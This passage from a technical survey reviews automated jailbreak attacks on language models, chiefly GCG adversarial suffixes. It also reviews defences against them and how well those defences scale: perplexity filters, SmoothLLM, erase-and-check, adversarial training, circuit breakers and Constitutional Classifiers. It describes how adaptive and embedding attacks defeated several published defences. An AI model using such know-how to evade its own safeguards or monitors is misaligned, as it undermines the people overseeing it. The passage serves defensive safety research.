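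Automated attacks can find weaknesses that people miss. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried four kinds of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attempts, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues used an automated, gradient-free search to defeat the strongest safeguards in commercial use. Some safeguards of this kind had withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

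There is much less direct evidence on how closed models handle optimised strings. Strings optimised on Qwen3-4B almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that only tested transfer. A full GCG attack would require a model's developer to run the search or give testers access to the weights. The developer or testers could then measure the effect of reasoning by repeating the search on the same model at several levels of reasoning effort, including attempts to make it skip its reasoning.

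## Which defences hold, and do they scale?

A developer can block adversarial strings before they reach the model, train the model to resist them, or check the replies before a user sees them. Most published tests of these defences used models with about seven or eight billion parameters, so little is known about how well the defences work on larger models.

### Filtering out nonsense

GCG's suffixes look like junk to a language model as well as to a person. A perplexity filter uses this by measuring how surprising a prompt's tokens are on average. In the version that Jain and colleagues tested, a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens passes if

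$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) < T$$

The left side is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity, and $T$ is a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the tokens of a bread request have a typical probability of 0.1, which contributes 2.3 each, and the tokens of a suffix have a probability of 0.00001, which contributes 11.5 each. Twenty tokens of each average 6.9, far above the plain request's 2.3. But if the request is 180 tokens long, the same suffix raises the average to only 3.2 and may pass the filter. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which checks the prompt ten tokens at a time.

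The threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. On five models with six or seven billion parameters, the basic filter caught at least 99% of prompts with a GCG suffix, and the windowed filter caught all of them. When GCG also had to search for fluent suffixes, the attack lost most of its effectiveness, and only about 20% of the suffixes got past the windowed filter.

The filters also block harmless text. On average, 6.3% of ordinary instructions failed the basic filter and 8.9% failed the windowed one. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the basic filter blocks about 630 harmless prompts for each attack it catches. Jain and colleagues consider this too many for a filter used alone, but suggest passing suspicious prompts to a second defence instead of rejecting them.

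Attackers can also use natural-looking text, which some newer searches produce. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes perplexity filters as good at isolating GCG but less effective against other attacks. The false alarm rate varied from 3% to 11% among five models of nearly the same size, but this study didn't compare different sizes within a model family.

Another defence is to paraphrase the prompt. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no adversarial suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by 10% to 15%.

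### Scrambling and voting

GCG suffixes are fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes $N$ copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them, so it doesn't require locating the suffix. A judge classifies each reply as jailbroken or not, and the user receives one of the replies from the majority group.

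If each scrambled copy independently has a probability $\alpha$ of defeating the attack, the defence works with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.8, a majority vote over eleven copies defeats the attack 98.8% of the time. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, it does so only 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only if scrambling tends to break the attack in most copies.

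GCG's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both with eight or more copies and enough scrambling. Even two copies reduced it to 14% and 3%. An attack that Robey and colleagues adapted to SmoothLLM did no better. The defence also cut the success rate of PAIR, whose prompts are readable, but only by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee by assuming that a suffix fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. They can then calculate $\alpha$ from how often random changes alter at least $k$ of the suffix's characters. Real suffixes don't have such a sharp threshold, because which characters change also matters. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) revisits this assumption and proposes a probabilistic version of the guarantee.

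Scrambling also makes harmless requests harder to read. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this an unfavourable trade-off and looks for changes that preserve meaning instead.

Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find a suffix, whereas SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 to defend against it. But the attacker runs the search once, while the developer has to process $N$ copies of every user's message. This multiplies the compute for each message by $N$ whatever the model's size, so it adds more FLOPs for larger models. Larger models might understand scrambled requests better and lose less accuracy, but the main experiments didn't compare sizes.

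### Deleting tokens, with a guarantee

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile a suffix is. Its procedure, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit $d$. It runs a safety filter on the original prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

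Suppose the filter flags "How do I bake a loaf?" and an attacker adds 20 tokens. After 20 deletions, the filter checks the original question alone and flags it, whatever the 20 tokens were. The guarantee therefore covers every suffix of up to $d$ tokens, including those from search methods that don't exist yet. It doesn't hold if the suffix is longer than $d$ tokens, if the filter doesn't flag the original request as harmful, or if the attacker rewords the request.

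The guarantee covers the same share of harmful requests that the filter recognises without an attack. That share was 92% on AdvBench with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned for the job. With up to 20 deletions, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%.

Guarantees against strings in other positions require far more computation. For a 30-token request with 20 adversarial tokens, checking for a suffix takes 21 runs of the filter. If the 20 tokens could form a block anywhere in the prompt, it takes about 800 runs. If the attacker can scatter tokens, the procedure has to try every combination of deletions, which means over 768,000 runs for up to six deletions from a 30-token prompt. In the experiments, checking up to six deletions took 28 seconds per prompt,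 even with DistilBERT.

A faster version checks only a random sample of the shortened prompts. Checking 30% of them detected over 90% of GCG attacks on the filter in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt, but this version doesn't guarantee detection. When DistilBERT checked only the full prompt, 12 GCG tokens were enough to make it miss every harmful request, so a separate filter can be as easy to fool as a chatbot.

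The compute that erase-and-check needs depends on the filter and the prompt length, not on the size of the chatbot it protects. As the filter, DistilBERT was up to 20 times faster than Llama 2 at checking for suffixes, and more accurate. Only DistilBERT had special training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filter size.

### Training on GCG's own attacks

Jain and colleagues' early attempt at adversarial training used harmful prompts written by people, because running GCG during training took too much compute. This training changed the attack's success rate by about one percentage point. Mazeika and colleagues made it practical to run GCG during training with R2D2, a method that keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves them gradually instead of starting each search again. At each training step, the program takes eight prompts from the pool, runs five steps of GCG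 on each against the current model, and then updates the model. It regularly resets some of the prompts to keep the pool varied.

The update combines ordinary instruction training with two losses for an attacked prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1-p(\text{target opening}\mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x)$$

The "away" loss is 2.3 when an attack makes the target opening 90% likely, and 0.01 when the opening is only 1% likely. The "toward" loss trains the model on what to write instead.

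Training a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model took 16 hours on eight graphics processors, or 128 processor-hours. A full GCG search takes about 20 minutes per prompt, so running one for each of the 4,000 prompt updates would have taken over 1,300 processor-hours. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with about 30% for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. On a test of conversation and general knowledge, the trained model scored 6.0 and Mistral's own instruction-tuned version scored 6.5.

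R2D2 helped against every attack in the study, but less against those unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. Even the GCG result may overstate the defence's strength, because the "away" loss pushes down the same kind of probability that GCG tries to raise. An attack with a different objective could find weaknesses that this training did not fix. Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to only one model, so its effect at other sizes is unknown.

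### Short suffixes in training, long ones in attacks

Longer suffixes give an attacker more tokens to work with, and adversarial training on them is slower. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer can train on much shorter suffixes than the attacker uses, because the training length needed to defend against suffixes of length $M$ grows only as $\sqrt{M}$.

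They prove this for a simplified transformer with one linear attention layer, which learns to fit a line from examples in its prompt. The attacker adds $M_{\text{test}}$ corrupted examples, and the model has trained against $M_{\text{train}}$ of them. Under assumptions about the data and the attack, the model's error is at most

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

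where $N$ is now the number of clean examples and $d$ the number of values in each. If the attacker uses four times as many corrupted examples, the last term becomes 16 times larger. Doubling the number in training brings it back down. The result describes growth and leaves out constants, so it doesn't mean that ten-token training suffixes are enough to stop a 100-token attack. It also assumes that the attacker's addition isn't much longer than the original prompt.

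Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models with seven or eight billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on every model, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. These results support the practical advice more than they support the square root, because many other formulas that rise with attack length and fall with training length would also correlate with success.

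The training also protected Vicuna-7B against some attacks that don't use suffixes. DeepInception, in the last row below, is a handwritten jailbreak based on nested fictional scenes.

| Length of training suffixes | None | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of training | – | 10.2 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| Success of PAIR | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
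| Success of DeepInception | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PAIR still succeeded on about half the requests, and longer training suffixes didn't help. All the models became somewhat less useful on ordinary instructions. Since they were nearly the same size, the experiments can't show whether larger models need longer training suffixes. Among the classifiers Howe and colleagues trained, larger ones needed fewer attacked examples but more computation.

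### Intervening inside the model

Circuit breakers target the model's internal representation of harmful content rather than its opening words. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) fine-tunes a model so that its activations move away from their usual pattern when it processes harmful content, which disrupts the reply. This should help even after a compliant opening, where ordinary safety training is weak. When the researchers wrote the start of a harmful reply for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its activations shifted as intended.

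*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models by optimising input embeddings directly, after a few changes to an existing attack. The result might not carry over to suffixes, which can use only real tokens, but it shows that the original tests overestimated the models' resistance to embedding attacks.

Latent adversarial training is similar to ordinary adversarial training, but the attacks change the model's activations instead of the prompt's tokens, which avoids GCG's slow search. Researchers hope that a model trained to behave well despite such changes will also resist prompts that would cause them. Yu and colleagues trained their version of Llama-3-8B in a similar way, and GCG still broke it at least once. No one seems to have tested circuit breakers or latent adversarial training over a wide range of model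 sizes.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from people testing their own defences, often with GCG at its standard settings. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers and Meta-SecAlign, with attacks chosen and tuned for each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. These adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 was robust. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario.

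A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. The evidence is especially weak when the attacks are adversarial token strings, because Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based text attacks still unreliable and generally recommend other methods.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation and didn't measure how much harder each defence made an attack. They argue that a defence isn't truly secure if an attacker can beat it with a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors. Jain and colleagues set a lower standard, under which a defence is valuable if it makes attacks much harder, especially when the attacker can't see the defence's parameters. A company that wants to discourage casual misuse might reasonably accept this lower standard. It is much less suitable for protecting information that could help someone build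 a weapon, because one determined attacker may be enough to cause a disaster.

### Protecting the product instead of the model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They used a language model to generate examples of both, then translated the examples, reworded them and disguised them with known jailbreaks to make training data. The output classifier scores the reply as the chatbot generates it and can stop it partway through.

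Such a system can withstand a suffix that makes the chatbot comply, because the output classifier can detect the harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from human testers. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% with it. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The chatbot's weights were the same in the last three cases, so anyone who obtained them could run the chatbot without the classifiers' protection.

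About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, looking for a universal jailbreak that would work on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a chatbot nearly useless. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the chatbot alone and added 23.7% to the cost of running it. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, but it didn't face the same human testing.

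A classifier's effectiveness also depends on the software around it. In one test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the reply, which made it seem that the tester had found a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute required in several steps. They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt and so can detect disguised answers. They then added a less compute-intensive classifier to screen conversations for ones that needed a closer look. In the final version, a linear probe screens conversations by computing a weighted sum of the chatbot's own activations. In a month of ordinary traffic, it passed about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier.

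| System | Compute, relative to the earlier system | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The savings in compute are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but experts outside the bounty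 programme found some for the two-classifier version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

These tests come closer than most to what Nasr and colleagues ask for, because people attacked the actual system and earned money for succeeding. But the tests didn't use gradient searches for strings, and they covered only a narrow set of weapons questions. A classifier trained on those subjects doesn't protect against other requests, such as those for fake reviews.

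### Larger classifiers and cheaper probes

Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of size on the classifiers rather than the chatbot. They trained classifiers of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same amount of data and set each to the same false alarm rate. Larger classifiers consistently caught more jailbreaks. More training data and more kinds of disguise in that data also helped. The jailbreaks came from a fixed set, so the test doesn't show how much harder an attacker would have to work against a larger classifier.

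When a classifier protects a chatbot, the chatbot's size may matter little. Cunningham and colleagues compared systems protecting different Claude models and argued that the choice of model hardly affected the results, because the system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They didn't test this by putting the same classifier around chatbots of several sizes.

Linear probes take a smaller share of a chatbot's total computation as the model grows. For a model with $L$ layers and $d$ numbers per activation, a probe on every layer takes about $2Ld$ FLOPs per token. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, Google's Gemma 3 27B, the probe takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while running the model takes about 54 billion, over 140,000 times as many. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with $Ld^2$, so doubling $d$ about halves the probe's share.
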